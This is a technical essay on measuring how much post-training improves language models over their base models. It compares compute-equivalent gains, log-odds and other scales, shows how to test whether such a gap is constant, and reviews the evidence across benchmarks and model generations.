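On one benchmark, using the CEG amounts to measuring the gap on whichever scale makes the base curve a straight line against the logarithm of compute. If base scores rise by $m$ points per unit of $\ln C$, a gain of $g$ points has a CEG of $e^{g/m}$, so a constant CEG is a constant accuracy difference, and the prediction for the later checkpoint is 90%. If base scores follow the straight lines that Hu and colleagues fitted to $\ln(-\ln P)$, a constant CEG is a constant ratio of log success rates, and the prediction is 80%. This is better than choosing a scale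 by taste, because a developer can measure the base curve before post-training, but it doesn't guarantee that the gap will be constant.

Unless post-training has no effect, the log-odds shift and the CEG can both be constant across benchmarks only if every benchmark has the same slope. If post-training has a CEG of 10 on every benchmark, the shift on each is $\beta \ln 10$, which is 1.15 where the slope $\beta$ is 0.5 and 0.23 where it is 0.1. Starting from 20%, the score would rise to 44% on the steep benchmark and only 24% on the flat one. A constant CEG thus means that post-training helps most where pretraining helps most. A constant log-odds shift would raise both scores equally, and the flat benchmark would have a far larger CEG.

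Under the straight-line assumption, the logarithm of the CEG is the gain in points divided by the slope, so a difference in slope alone could produce the Minerva estimates of 1,700 on MATH and 5 on GSM8K. The logarithm of 1,700 is 4.6 times the logarithm of 5, so the gain in points would be the same on both benchmarks if base scores rose 4.6 times as fast on GSM8K as on MATH. Readers can't tell from the CEGs alone whether fine-tuning helped more on MATH or extra pretraining helped less.

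Capability index points also correct for slope. If each benchmark's log-odds depend on a single capability, and that capability rises steadily with the logarithm of compute, a given index gain has the same CEG on every benchmark. The CEG is then the index gain converted to compute. This equivalence does not hold for the exceptions that Ho and colleagues found, such as models that are better at coding than expected from their index value.

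### Extra compute needed and compute saved

The CEG as defined so far is the extra compute a base model would need to match the post-trained score. It can also be defined as the compute that post-training saves, which is found by identifying the smaller post-trained model that matches the original base score. Davidson and colleagues consider both definitions valid and warn that they give different answers when the CEG varies with scale.

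Suppose each tenfold increase in compute adds 1 to the log-odds of base models and 1.5 to the log-odds of post-trained ones. The two curves then move apart as models grow:

| | Small model | Model with 100 times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| Base score | 12% | 50% |
| Post-trained score | 27% | 88% |
| Extra compute a base model would need | 10 times | 100 times |
| Compute that post-training saves | 4.6 times | 22 times |

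Both multiples are horizontal distances between the same two curves, measured at different scores. The extra compute is the distance at the post-trained score, and the compute saved is the distance at the lower base score. The extra compute is larger here because the curves are further apart at higher scores. It would be the smaller of the two if the curves converged as scores rose, and the multiples would be equal if the horizontal distance were the same at every score.

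Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, deal with this by replacing the single multiple with a function of compute. They define $f(C)$ so that a new training method with compute $C/f(C)$ performs as well as an old one with compute $C$. For post-training, the old method would be pretraining alone and the new one pretraining followed by post-training. An ordinary CEG is the value of $f$ at one amount of compute. If $f$ is constant, one measurement is enough. Where the old method's performance has levelled off, $f$ may be undefined, because the old method could not match the new one with any amount of compute.

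Gundlach and colleagues studied pretraining methods, not post-training, but their results show how much a compute multiple can vary with the performance level chosen. They compared the Transformer, the design behind most current language models, with the older LSTM. They measured performance by pretraining loss, after subtracting the part that no model can remove. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach a loss of 2.5.

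The growth follows from the curves they fitted. The Transformer's loss fell in proportion to $C^{-0.093}$ and the LSTM's in proportion to $C^{-0.067}$. Setting the two losses equal and solving for $f$ gives

$$f(C) \propto C^{\,1 - 0.067/0.093} = C^{\,0.28},$$

so each tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute multiplies the Transformer's advantage by about 1.9. By contrast, a set of later improvements to the Transformer, such as a better way of encoding word order, left the exponent almost unchanged (0.089 before and 0.093 after). For improvements like these, a single multiple is a reasonable summary.

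Extending such a function far beyond the data gives unreliable estimates. Gundlach and colleagues estimated that all the innovations they considered gave a combined gain of 3,360 times at 2023 levels of compute, which were hundreds of thousands of times larger than the levels in their experiments. When they changed the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, this estimate ranged from 485 to 35,860, even with the curve held fixed at a point within their data.

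The multiple also depends on the baseline. In their projections, the advantage of a recent type of Transformer over an LSTM grows by about 63% a year as developers use more compute, while its advantage over an ordinary Transformer stays at a factor of 2. A developer who keeps comparing new post-trained models with an old family of base models could likewise see the CEG grow even if post-training had not improved.

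You can't simply multiply the compute multiples of separate improvements to get their combined effect, either. Gundlach and colleagues measured a combined gain of 7.9 times from the changes they tested, whereas the product of the individual gains was 21.7. Davidson and colleagues had suspected something similar for post-training enhancements but lacked the data to check. Their figure of 3,900 for InstructGPT is a product of two bounds, so it deserves extra caution.

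It is unclear whether the CEG of post-training should grow or shrink with scale. Davidson and colleagues note that chain-of-thought prompting usually helps larger models more, and that small models struggled to learn to use tools. But Eli and Joel cite an OpenAI statement that GPT-4 gained less from fine-tuning than GPT-3.5 did. Within a single training run, plateaus in the base score cause further problems, which a later section covers.

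### The estimate for reasoning models

In 2025, Epoch AI estimated the CEG of reasoning training, the reinforcement learning and fine-tuning that teach a model to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, was the first widely known model trained this way, and its likely predecessor was GPT-4o. Epoch AI fitted a logistic curve relating the benchmark scores of OpenAI's GPT models to their pretraining compute. It then found the compute at which the curve reached o1's score and divided it by GPT-4o's compute.

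On GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult multiple-choice science questions, this gave a CEG of about 9. Epoch AI repeated the calculation on two mathematics benchmarks, with several versions of o1 and its successor o3, and with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The estimates ranged from 1 to 100, with a central value of about 10.

The results varied by benchmark and developer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, when allowed to think for up to 64,000 tokens, had a CEG four times as high on Mock AIME, a set of competition problems, as on GPQA Diamond. OpenAI's models had a higher CEG on Mock AIME than on MATH, while Claude had a higher CEG on MATH. On about 10% of a wider set of benchmarks, reasoning models showed essentially no improvement, which corresponds to a CEG of about 1. These included GeoBench, which tests whether a model can tell where a photograph was taken.

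The central value of 10 includes both better training and more computation per answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor, and extended thinking multiplied its output by another 10 to 20. Epoch AI compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking and concluded that training and longer thinking contributed about equally. If the total is 10, each would contribute a factor of about 3.2.

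Epoch AI calls the estimates highly uncertain. It had few models to fit, and it had to guess which earlier model each reasoning model came from. The newer models on the curve benefited from better pretraining methods as well as more compute. This makes compute look more effective than it was, so the curve is too steep and the CEG is too low.

GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were already post-trained chat models, so the estimate covers only what reasoning training and longer thinking added to earlier post-training. The full gap between base and post-trained models could be considerably larger on tasks where a base model has trouble answering at all.

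Most newer work doesn't measure the post-training gap. In a later review of progress in AI software, Epoch AI still gives a gain of roughly 10 for early reasoning models, but says there is too little public data on post-training compute to estimate a reliable trend. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) reports that the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability fell by a factor of 16 to 60 each year between 2023 and 2025. This yearly rate covers the whole field and includes better pretraining, so it can't be used as the post-training gap of any one model.

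Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that reasoning models made a one-off jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. If the gap keeps widening, the early figure, measured on the first reasoning models, will understate the later difference. But developers also changed other things over the same few months, such as how much computation models use per answer, so reasoning training may not explain all of the faster trend.

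### Multiples of task length

METR's time horizon gives another kind of multiple, in units of task length instead of compute. It is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that a model completes half the time. METR estimates it by fitting a logistic curve to the model's success rate against the logarithm of task length. If $T$ is the length of a task and $h$ is the time horizon, the chance of success is

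$$p = \sigma\big(\gamma(\ln h - \ln T)\big),$$

where $\gamma$ describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If post-training adds $\delta$ to the log-odds at every length, the new horizon is $h\,e^{\delta/\gamma}$. This is the formula for the CEG with task length in place of compute.

For example, suppose a base model succeeds on 80% of 15-minute tasks and 50% of one-hour tasks, so $\gamma$ is 1. If post-training quadruples the odds of success at every length, the model will succeed on 80% of one-hour tasks and 50% of four-hour tasks, so its time horizon is four times as long. If the base model had reached 80% only on six-minute tasks, $\gamma$ would be 0.6, and quadrupling the odds would have made the horizon ten times as long. The multiple is the same at every success rate only if post-training leaves $\gamma$ unchanged.

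A length multiple requires fewer models than a CEG, because it can be measured with just the two models being compared and a set of tasks of different lengths, while a CEG requires a series of base models. But skilled people have to be timed on the tasks, and some tasks have to be short enough for the base model to complete. If the base model fails nearly every task, its horizon is shorter than the shortest task and the multiple depends on guesswork.

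A length multiple can be converted into a compute multiple when the time horizon of base models grows as a power of compute. Epoch AI suggests that the logarithm of the time horizon is more plausibly linear in the logarithm of compute than ordinary benchmark scores are. If the horizon is proportional to $C^{\kappa}$, where $C$ is compute, making it four times as long is equivalent to multiplying compute by $4^{1/\kappa}$, which is 16 for a $\kappa$ of 0.5 and 1,024 for a $\kappa$ of 0.2. The length multiple doesn't depend on $\kappa$, so it stays at four even when extra pretraining does little to lengthen the horizon.

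## How to test whether a gap is constant

On a single benchmark, a scale chosen after the fact can usually make the gap constant for any number of checkpoints, as the first section noted. An equation named after the mathematician Niels Henrik Abel extends this to every possible base score. Write the post-trained score as a function of the base score, $a = F(b)$. Suppose that $F$ is continuous and strictly increasing, and that post-training raises every base score between 0% and 100%. Abel's equation asks for a function $g$ such that

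$$g(F(b)) = g(b) + 1.$$

Under these conditions, an increasing solution always exists, and on that scale the gap is 1 at every base score.

Suppose a model with base score $b$ on some benchmark scores $F(b) = b + \tfrac12 b(1-b)$ after post-training. Post-training then adds 8 points to a base score of 20%, 12.5 points to 50% and 4.5 points to 90%. This gap isn't constant in points, ratios or log-odds.

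1. Give a score of 20% the value 0. Post-training takes 20% to 28%, so 28% gets the value 1.
2. Apply the rule again, treating 28% as a base score. It rises to 38.1%, which gets the value 2. Continuing, 49.9% gets 3 and 62.4% gets 4. In the other direction, 14% rises to 20%, so 14% gets −1.
3. Between 20% and 28%, choose any increasing curve from 0 to 1. A straight line gives 24% the value 0.5.
4. The rule then determines all other values. For example, 24% rises to 33.1%, so 33.1% gets 1.5.

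The choice in step 3 is arbitrary, so infinitely many such scales fit this benchmark perfectly. The benchmark can't show which scale is better, but the scales give different predictions for other benchmarks. Suppose that on a second benchmark, post-training raises one checkpoint from 24% to 38.1%, and a later checkpoint has a base score of 28%. The straight-line version predicts a post-trained score of 44.2% for the later checkpoint. A version that gives 24% the value 0.3 instead of 0.5, with straight lines on either side, predicts 47.5%.

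The test should check whether the gap, measured on a scale fixed in advance, stays constant on new benchmarks or checkpoints. If the gap is the same on two benchmarks, any checkpoints with equal base scores on them must also have equal post-trained scores, so unequal post-trained scores would show that the gap is not constant.

A weaker claim is that the gap is constant on each benchmark but differs between them. Even this requires more than a separate Abel scale for each benchmark. If one scale $g$ works for both rules, with gaps $c_1$ and $c_2$, then

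$$g(F_1(F_2(b))) = g(b) + c_1 + c_2 = g(F_2(F_1(b))),$$

so applying the two rules in either order must give the same score. Suppose post-training adds 10 points on one benchmark and multiplies the score by 1.5 on another. Starting from 20%, adding first gives 45% and multiplying first gives 40%, so no single scale makes both gaps constant. The CEG avoids this problem because it uses a different scale for each benchmark, fitted to base scores alone.

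### Changes in rank order

A reversal in the order of two checkpoints rules out every increasing scale, as the first section noted. If one checkpoint rises from 40% to 75% and another from 45% to 65%, the first starts lower and ends higher, so

$$g(0.75) - g(0.40) > g(0.65) - g(0.45).$$

Two checkpoints with equal base scores and different post-trained scores also rule out a constant gap. But if post-training raises every score and preserves the order, including any ties, the gap will be constant on an Abel scale. On a single benchmark, therefore, only the rank order and the direction of the change can rule out a constant gap on every possible scale.

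Psychologists call this the problem of removable interactions. Two factors interact when the effect of one depends on the other, as when the effect of post-training depends on the checkpoint. Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, argued that response probabilities matter only as evidence about an underlying quantity, so researchers have to specify how the two are related. In an example from *Discourse on measurement*, two influences that add up in memory strength can appear to interact in the probability of recall, because that probability does not rise linearly with strength.

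A change of scale can remove some interactions but never one that crosses over, a distinction Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2012) attribute to Loftus in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*. With two checkpoints, a crossover occurs if post-training reverses their order, or if it helps one and harms the other.

An interaction is removable if some change of scale makes the gaps equal, which can be checked with simple arithmetic. Suppose post-training takes an earlier checkpoint from 20% to 50% and a later one from 60% to 70%. The gaps are 30 and 10 points, which differ by 20 and add up to 40. The later checkpoint leads by 40 points before post-training and 20 after, which also differ by 20 and add up to 60. Two numbers have the same sign exactly when their difference is smaller than their sum, ignoring signs. Here 20 is smaller than both 40 and 60, so the two gaps have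 the same sign, as do the two leads, and some scale makes the gaps equal. *Buy three but get only two* (Garcia-Marques, Garcia-Marques and Brauer, 2014) makes the more general claim that the smallest of the three effects in such a two-by-two design is always uninterpretable.

Limiting the shape of the curve that relates ability to benchmark score makes more results informative about whether a gap is constant. *The geometry of G × E* (2026), a genetics paper, proves that if effects add up on one scale, converting to another with a curve that only gets steeper can create interactions in only one direction. If benchmark scores were such a curve of ability, a constant gain in ability would never add fewer points at a higher base score. Gains in points that grew with the base score over some checkpoints and shrank over others would therefore rule out a constant gain on any scale of this kind.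 They would not rule out a constant gain in log-odds, because the curve from log-odds to accuracy is S-shaped and can produce both patterns.

Chance can also reverse the order of two checkpoints. For scores near 60% on separate sets of 200 questions, the standard error of a difference (its typical chance error) is about 4.9 points. To show a convincing reversal, one checkpoint would therefore need to lead the other by roughly 8 points before post-training and trail it by roughly 8 points afterward. A run with 20 checkpoints has 190 pairs, so some will probably swap places by chance, and picking the most striking pair would exaggerate the evidence. *The monotonic linear model* (2024) presents a formal test for removable interactions.

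Even a real reversal may not matter much. If one checkpoint goes from 60% to 80% and another from 61% to 79%, the gap is not exactly constant on any scale, but adding the first checkpoint's 20-point gap to 61% predicts 81%, which is only 2 points too high. *Choice of phenotype scale is critical in biobank-based G×E tests* (2026) points out that when effects are additive on one scale, any nonlinear change of scale produces interactions that a large enough study will detect. With enough questions, a test for exact constancy would therefore reject nearly every scale, including some that predict well.

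### What medical statisticians found

Medical researchers have compared the same measures on far more data than exist for post-training. A meta-analysis combines several trials of a treatment, and the event rate among untreated patients usually varies from trial to trial. The untreated rate corresponds to the base score and the treated rate to the post-trained score. Researchers look for the measure of the treatment's effect that varies least between trials.

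*Heterogeneity and statistical significance in meta-analysis* (Engels, Schmid and colleagues, 2000) compared risk differences and odds ratios across 125 meta-analyses. Effects often varied between trials on both scales, but risk differences usually varied more. *Issues in the selection of a summary statistic in meta-analysis* (Deeks, 2002) used 551 systematic reviews and found that risk ratios and odds ratios were on average more consistent than risk differences, with no average difference in consistency between the two ratios.

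Zhao, Slate and colleagues repeated the comparison on 64,929 meta-analyses in *Empirical comparisons of heterogeneity magnitudes* (2022). Their main measure, $I^2$, estimates the share of the variation in results that reflects real differences between trials rather than chance. It was higher for the risk difference than for the ratios in about 40% of the meta-analyses, and lower in 10% to 15%. They present this only as supporting evidence, partly because $I^2$ rises with trial size even when the real variation stays the same.

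Tests may detect variation more easily on some scales than others, which could make the evidence look more one-sided than it is. Shrier, Poole and VanderWeele (2015), in *Is the risk difference really a more heterogeneous measure?*, give an example in which a treatment has no effect in one population, where 20.6% of patients recover either way, and raises recovery from 27% to 46% in another. The effect varies on every scale, but with 75 patients in each group, a standard test would detect the variation 47% of the time using risk differences and 35% of the time using odds ratios. Counting how often tests reject constancy on each scale could therefore make odds ratios look more constant than they are. Shrier and colleagues note that the bias can also go the other way, and conclude that the surveys don't justify avoiding any of the three measures.

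Schmidt, Dudbridge and Groenwold (2016) accepted this point but replied that the odds ratio also has theoretical support, because a constant risk difference can push a rate above 100%.

Ding and VanderWeele (2015), in *The Differential Geometry of Homogeneity Spaces Across Effect Scales*, treated three of the four rates as uniform random numbers between 0 and 1 and calculated how often some possible fourth rate would make the two effects equal. Such a rate existed two-thirds of the time for the risk difference, three-quarters of the time for the risk ratio and always for the odds ratio. They acknowledge that real rates may not be uniformly distributed.

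Post-training usually raises scores, which changes the results for the success and failure ratios. If the known effect is a rise, a constant success ratio predicts a score between 0 and 100% only half the time. A constant difference still does so two-thirds of the time, and a constant failure ratio, like a constant odds ratio, always does.

Linbo Wang (2022), in *On the homogeneity of measures for binary associations*, objects that such calculations depend on which quantities are treated as random. He constructs an artificial alternative to the untreated rate that reverses the ranking of the risk ratio and the odds ratio, and argues that there is no reason to expect nature to follow the quantities people find convenient. His objection is sound as far as it goes, since a prediction between 0% and 100% can still be wrong. But a developer always starts from a known base score, so a scale that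 predicts 110% has a practical defect.

The medical results don't transfer directly to language models, but one of them suggests including the failure ratio in any comparison of scales. In a second sample of 114 meta-analyses, Deeks found that treatments meant to prevent a bad outcome prevented the most cases where the untreated rate was highest, which fits a constant risk ratio for that outcome. On a benchmark, the bad outcome is a wrong answer, so the corresponding measure is the failure ratio. Deeks also warned against choosing a scale only by comparing tests of variation, mainly because most meta-analyses contain few trials. A developer with only a few checkpoints also has too little data to rely on those tests alone.

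### Predicting scores held out of the fit

A fairer comparison judges every scale by how well it predicts post-trained scores that played no part in estimating the gap:

1. Set aside some checkpoints or benchmarks. Before looking at their post-trained scores, choose the scales, the corrections for chance and ceiling, and the number of attempts per question.
2. For each scale, use the remaining pairs of scores to find the constant gap $c$ that gives the smallest errors in accuracy points.
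3. Predict each held-out score from its base score, $\hat a = g^{-1}(g(b)+c)$. Cap predictions at the ceiling, and report how many needed a cap.
4. Compare the average size of the errors, in accuracy points, across all the scales.

The errors need a common unit because the same error in log-odds can correspond to very different errors in points. A prediction that is too high by 1 in log-odds is off by 23 points if the true score is 50%, but by only 2 points if the true score is 97%. If failures near 100% matter most, the developer can also compare errors in the logarithm of the failure rate, using that unit for the predictions from every scale.

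What to hold out depends on the claim being tested. To test forecasts during a training run, a developer should hold out the latest checkpoints. Randomly chosen checkpoints would mostly fall between ones used in the fit, which would make them too easy to predict. To test whether a gap carries over between benchmarks, the developer should hold out whole benchmarks and keep close variants of a benchmark on the same side of the split. For a CEG, the developer can fit the base curve to all the base scores if those scores would be available when making a real forecast.

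The base scores also have to cover a wide range. If post-training raises one checkpoint from 45% to 60%, a constant difference predicts 65% for a later checkpoint with a base score of 50%, and a constant log-odds shift predicts 64.7%. No realistic test could distinguish these predictions, so if both were accurate, that would only show that either scale works over a narrow range of base scores.

It also helps to include a simple alternative, such as a straight line fitted to post-trained scores against base scores. If the line predicts better than every constant gap, the developer should use it. *A shape-constrained regression and wild bootstrap framework for reproducible drug synergy testing* (2026) recommends log-odds as the default for testing whether the effects of two drugs add up, and advises reporting results on at least two scales when the right one is uncertain. The same advice makes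 sense here, because publishing only the scale that predicted best would hide how close the others came.

### How many questions the test needs

Sampling error can make even a well-designed test uninformative. In the first section's example, scores of 20% and 50% for an early checkpoint and a base score of 60% for a later one gave predictions of 90% from the difference and 86% from log-odds. Suppose each score comes from a separate, independent set of $n = 200$ questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of a score $p$ as $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, which is 2.8, 3.5 and 3.5 points for the three scores. For the prediction from the difference, the errors combine to

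$$\sqrt{\frac{0.2(0.8) + 0.5(0.5) + 0.6(0.4)}{200}} = 0.057.$$

The standard error of a score's log-odds is approximately $1/\sqrt{np(1-p)}$. Combining the scores' standard errors gives 0.27 for the predicted log-odds, which is about 3.3 points at a score of 86%. With one standard error on either side, the predictions are 90 ± 5.7 and 86 ± 3.3, which are too close to tell apart.

The later checkpoint's actual post-trained score also has a sampling error, of 2 to 2.5 points. If the log-odds shift is constant, each score needs about 1,700 questions before the constant-difference prediction misses by two standard errors on average. If the difference is constant, about 670 questions per score are enough for equally strong evidence against a constant log-odds shift.

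Scoring the same questions each time helps because an unusually easy or hard set affects all the scores. For a single gap, Miller's formula is

$$SE_{a-b} = \sqrt{SE_a^2 + SE_b^2 - 2\,SE_a\,SE_b\,r},$$

where $r$ is the correlation between the two models' results on individual questions. For the rise from 20% to 50%, the standard error is 4.5 points with separate questions, and 3.8 with the same questions and a correlation of 0.3.

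Using the same questions for every score can help less when predicting a later score. If the gap is constant, the predicted score is the later base score plus the early post-trained score, minus the early base score. An easy set of questions raises both of the scores being added. Suppose each model always answers the same way, and stronger models get everything right that weaker ones do. Using the same 200 questions for every score, instead of a separate 200 for each, then slightly increases the standard error of a 90% prediction, from 5.7 to 5.9 points. But easy questions also raise the actual score, so the standard error of the difference between the predicted and actual scores falls from 6.1 to 5.5 points.

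Repeated answers can help much more. Sida Wang's *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) distinguishes the noise from choosing questions and the noise in a model's answers to a given question. If a developer only wants to predict scores on one fixed set of questions, only the answer noise matters, and averaging ten independent answers per question divides it by $\sqrt{10}$. In the example, the standard errors of the predictions would fall from 5.7 and 3.3 to at most 1.8 and 1.0. Collecting more answers doesn't reduce the noise from choosing questions, which still affects claims about new questions.

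On the 164 questions of the coding test HumanEval, two typical models needed to differ by 11 points for statistical significance when Wang ignored that they had answered the same questions. They needed to differ by 8 points when he compared them question by question, and by 2 to 4 points when he also averaged repeated answers. Averaging over checkpoints can help too. Wang used 500 software tasks to compare two training runs that started from the same checkpoint. The difference between them was 1.7 standard errors when he compared them task by task, and 3.5 when he also averaged each task's results over five consecutive checkpoints.

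Held-out predictions that use the same early gap share its error, so ten later checkpoints don't provide ten independent tests. A developer can allow for this by resampling the questions with replacement many times and repeating the whole test on each sample, including the estimate of the gap. The share of samples in which one scale beats another indicates how secure the ranking is. Related questions have to be sampled together. Miller found that allowing for related questions tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, and nearly doubled it on a test that repeats the same mathematics problems in several languages.

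## Whether the gap is constant across tasks and models

Most researchers who have compared base and post-trained models at scale were studying other questions, such as how much compute a target score requires or when a new skill will appear. Their results can still show whether a gap measured on one benchmark or model would have correctly predicted the score for another.

### Different benchmarks

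The broadest comparison comes from *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*. The researchers took about 5,000 models from a public leaderboard of open models and tested roughly 2,400 more themselves. For each of six benchmarks, they fitted a boundary that 98% of post-trained models should not exceed, given the pretraining compute $C$ of the base model:

$$q(C) = y_0 + L\,\sigma(a + \beta \log_{10} C).$$

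The boundary is an S-shaped curve that rises from a floor of $y_0$ to a ceiling of $y_0 + L$. It describes what good post-training, rather than the average recipe, achieves at a given level of compute. The researchers preferred the 98% level to the single best model because of outliers. For example, one post-trained version of a small Llama model scored 48% on the hardest problems of the MATH benchmark, while the next best version scored 8%. Measuring the gap to the best version instead of the next best would make it 40 points wider for that base model.

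The table gives the boundary at $10^{24}$ operations of pretraining compute. The last column describes how much post-training added to base models' scores, which the paper plots but does not list as numbers.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Boundary | Gain from post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following explicit instructions | 82.8% | Large |
| MATH Level 5 | Hard competition mathematics | 53.9% | Large |
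| BBH | A mixture of reasoning tasks | 70.0% | Much smaller |
| MMLU-Pro | Exam questions, mostly with ten options | 56.3% | Much smaller |
| MUSR | Multi-step reasoning about stories | 53.5% | Much smaller |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 42.4% | Much smaller |

This pattern held across the whole range of compute. Base models were already close to the boundary on MMLU-Pro but well below it on MATH Level 5 and IFEval, so the accuracy difference is not constant across these benchmarks.

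Log-odds don't fix this. The boundaries for MATH Level 5 and MMLU-Pro are at nearly the same height, so the same log-odds shift would put base models almost equally far below each, about 30 points for a shift of 1.3.

Correcting for guessing makes the gaps on MMLU-Pro and MATH Level 5 harder to reconcile. MMLU-Pro has a chance level of 10%, so its boundary of 56.3% corresponds to knowing about 51% of the answers. MATH Level 5 has almost no lucky guesses, so its boundary stays at 54%. After the correction, base models start lower on MATH Level 5 than on MMLU-Pro but end slightly higher. By the rank-order test, no single scale applied to the corrected scores can make these two gaps equal.

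A weakness of this comparison is that different models may set the boundary on different benchmarks. A model post-trained mainly on mathematics could define the MATH Level 5 boundary without affecting the MMLU-Pro boundary. The results therefore show that the best available post-training adds unequal amounts across benchmarks. A single general-purpose recipe might produce more even gains, although nothing in the data suggests they would be equal.

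Results on MUSR also suggest that the gap is not constant across models on a single benchmark. Larger base models did not clearly outscore smaller ones, but post-trained scores rose clearly with model size, which could not happen if the gap were constant on any measurement scale. This evidence is not conclusive because, here too, the post-trained scores are upper boundaries and not the results of one recipe.

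The gap also depends on when the post-training took place. The researchers fitted each boundary to one period's models and checked it against the next period's. On BBH, GPQA, MMLU-Pro and MUSR, the share of new models below the boundary stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98%. On MATH Level 5, too many new models exceeded it. Between the earliest and latest dates in the data, the estimated boundary for models with 13 billion weights rose from 3% to 94% on MATH Level 5, a log-odds shift of 6.2, and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro, a shift of 2.7 after correcting for guessing. Better base models account for some of both increases, but a mathematics gap measured in one year does not reliably predict the next year's.

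The CEG could in principle account for differences between benchmarks, because each benchmark has its own base curve. But when the researchers reduced the six scores to three underlying components, which together explained about 95% of the variation between models, only the first clearly rose with pretraining compute. If post-training improves a model along either of the other two, there may be no amount of extra pretraining that would have done the same.

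### Older and newer base models

A developer who applies last year's gap to this year's model assumes that both base models respond to post-training in the same way. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, give a strong reason to doubt this. They tested 56 base models with between 70 million and 70 billion weights on MMLU and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They then compared models trained before and after November 2023 using the formula

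$$A = \alpha \max(0, \log C - c_e) + \theta N + r + \varepsilon.$$

Here $A$ is accuracy, $C$ is pretraining compute, $r$ is the chance level and $\varepsilon$ is noise. Accuracy stays at the chance level until $\log C$ reaches the threshold $c_e$, then rises by $\alpha$ for each further unit. $N$ is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so $\theta$ is the average advantage of newer models with the same compute.

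Since $\theta N$ is outside the maximum, the formula adds the same number of accuracy points to newer models' scores at every level of compute, even where older models are still guessing. It also gives both groups the same threshold and slope.

The formula explained 90% of the variation in GSM8K scores and 94% in MMLU scores, but this good fit doesn't show that points are a better scale than log-odds. The estimated advantage on GSM8K was 19.1 points, which is a log-odds shift of 1.8 for a model starting at 5% and 0.8 for one starting at 50%. Choosing between the scales would require fitting both versions of the formula and comparing their predictions.

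The researchers suspected that newer models did better because their developers had already trained them on similar tasks. Some developers had put example instructions and answers into the pretraining data, and others had chosen their data by checking which mixtures raised benchmark scores. To test this, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues fine-tuned every model on the same task-specific data, about 100,000 multiple-choice examples for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics examples for GSM8K. They also ran a second experiment with older models only, in which they fine-tuned one copy of each model and left another alone, then fine-tuned both. The table shows the estimated advantage in accuracy points:

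| Comparison | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Newer over older base models | 7.3 | 19.1 |
| The same, after fine-tuning all models | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Fine-tuned over untouched older models | 8.6 | 22.3 |
| The same, after further fine-tuning of both groups | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The third row shows the gap between base and fine-tuned models in the usual sense, and it differs between the benchmarks. Dividing the MMLU gain by 0.75 to correct for four-option guessing raises it to 11.5 points, which is still about half the gain on GSM8K.

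The first two rows matter more for prediction. At the same compute, newer models started 19.1 points ahead on GSM8K and finished half a point ahead. For the gap to be constant on some scale, half a point near the top of the range would have to count as much as 19.1 points lower down, and none of the usual scales comes close to that.

Suppose fine-tuning raises an older model from 20% to 60%. A newer model with the same compute would start at about 39% and, going by these results, finish at about 60.5%. Applying the older model's accuracy difference or log-odds shift to the newer model predicts 79%. Applying the ratio of failure rates predicts 70%, and applying the ratio of log success rates predicts 74%. All four predictions are too high because the newer model already learned in pretraining some of what fine-tuning taught the older one.

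This explanation fits another result in the paper. On HellaSwag and ARC, a set of school science questions, newer models had no significant advantage when the researchers scored each answer by its probability as a continuation of the question. When the models answered the same questions in MMLU's format, choosing from a list of options, newer models led by roughly as much as they did on MMLU. A gap on a multiple-choice test may therefore depend as much on how familiar the base model is with the format as on what it knows about the subject.

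### Fine-tuning that makes a skill appear earlier

The formula above moves the whole curve up, but fine-tuning could instead move it sideways, so that weaker models start to succeed. Snell, Wallace and colleagues studied this in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), using OpenLLaMA models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters, saved at many stages of pretraining. They tested each model on GSM8K and MMLU, first with a few examples in the prompt and then after fine-tuning it on the task.

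Their measure of a base model's strength is its pretraining loss $L$, where lower is better. They describe performance as

$$\text{score} = A \max(E - L,\, 0) + B,$$

where $B$ is the floor, $A$ is the slope and $E$ is the loss at which the model begins to beat the floor. Fine-tuning raised $E$, so weaker models began to succeed, and more fine-tuning data raised it further. They modelled this as

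$$E(D) = k(\log D)^{\alpha} + C,$$

where $D$ is the amount of fine-tuning data and $k$, $\alpha$ and $C$ are fitted constants. At a given loss, the shift was about the same for all three model sizes.

In a hypothetical example, the floor is 2%, each fall of 0.1 in the loss adds 10 points, and fine-tuning moves the threshold from a loss of 1.8 to 2.0:

| Pretraining loss | Base score | Fine-tuned score | Gain in points | Success ratio | Log-odds shift |
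|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | 2% | 2% | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1.9 | 2% | 12% | 10 | 6 | 1.9 |
| 1.8 | 2% | 22% | 20 | 11 | 2.6 |
| 1.7 | 12% | 32% | 20 | 2.7 | 1.2 |
| 1.5 | 32% | 52% | 20 | 1.6 | 0.8 |

Fine-tuning adds nothing to the weakest model, because the base and fine-tuned scores are both still at the floor. Once the fine-tuned score passes its threshold and starts to rise, the gain grows as the base model gets stronger. After the base score passes its own threshold, the gain in points is constant, while the success ratio and log-odds shift fall.

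The first three models have the same base score and different fine-tuned scores, so no function of the base score can predict all three results. A developer who sees a base score of 2% can't tell whether fine-tuning will add 0 points or 20. The MUSR result could be an example of this, if the base models all scored close to chance. Base models probably score near the minimum on many dangerous-capability tests too.

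The gain is constant at lower losses because both curves are drawn as straight lines with the same slope. Snell and colleagues chose straight lines to locate the threshold, not to predict performance beyond it, and they note that an exponential curve has described later performance well in other work. Their results therefore support a sideways shift near the threshold more strongly than a constant difference in points beyond it.

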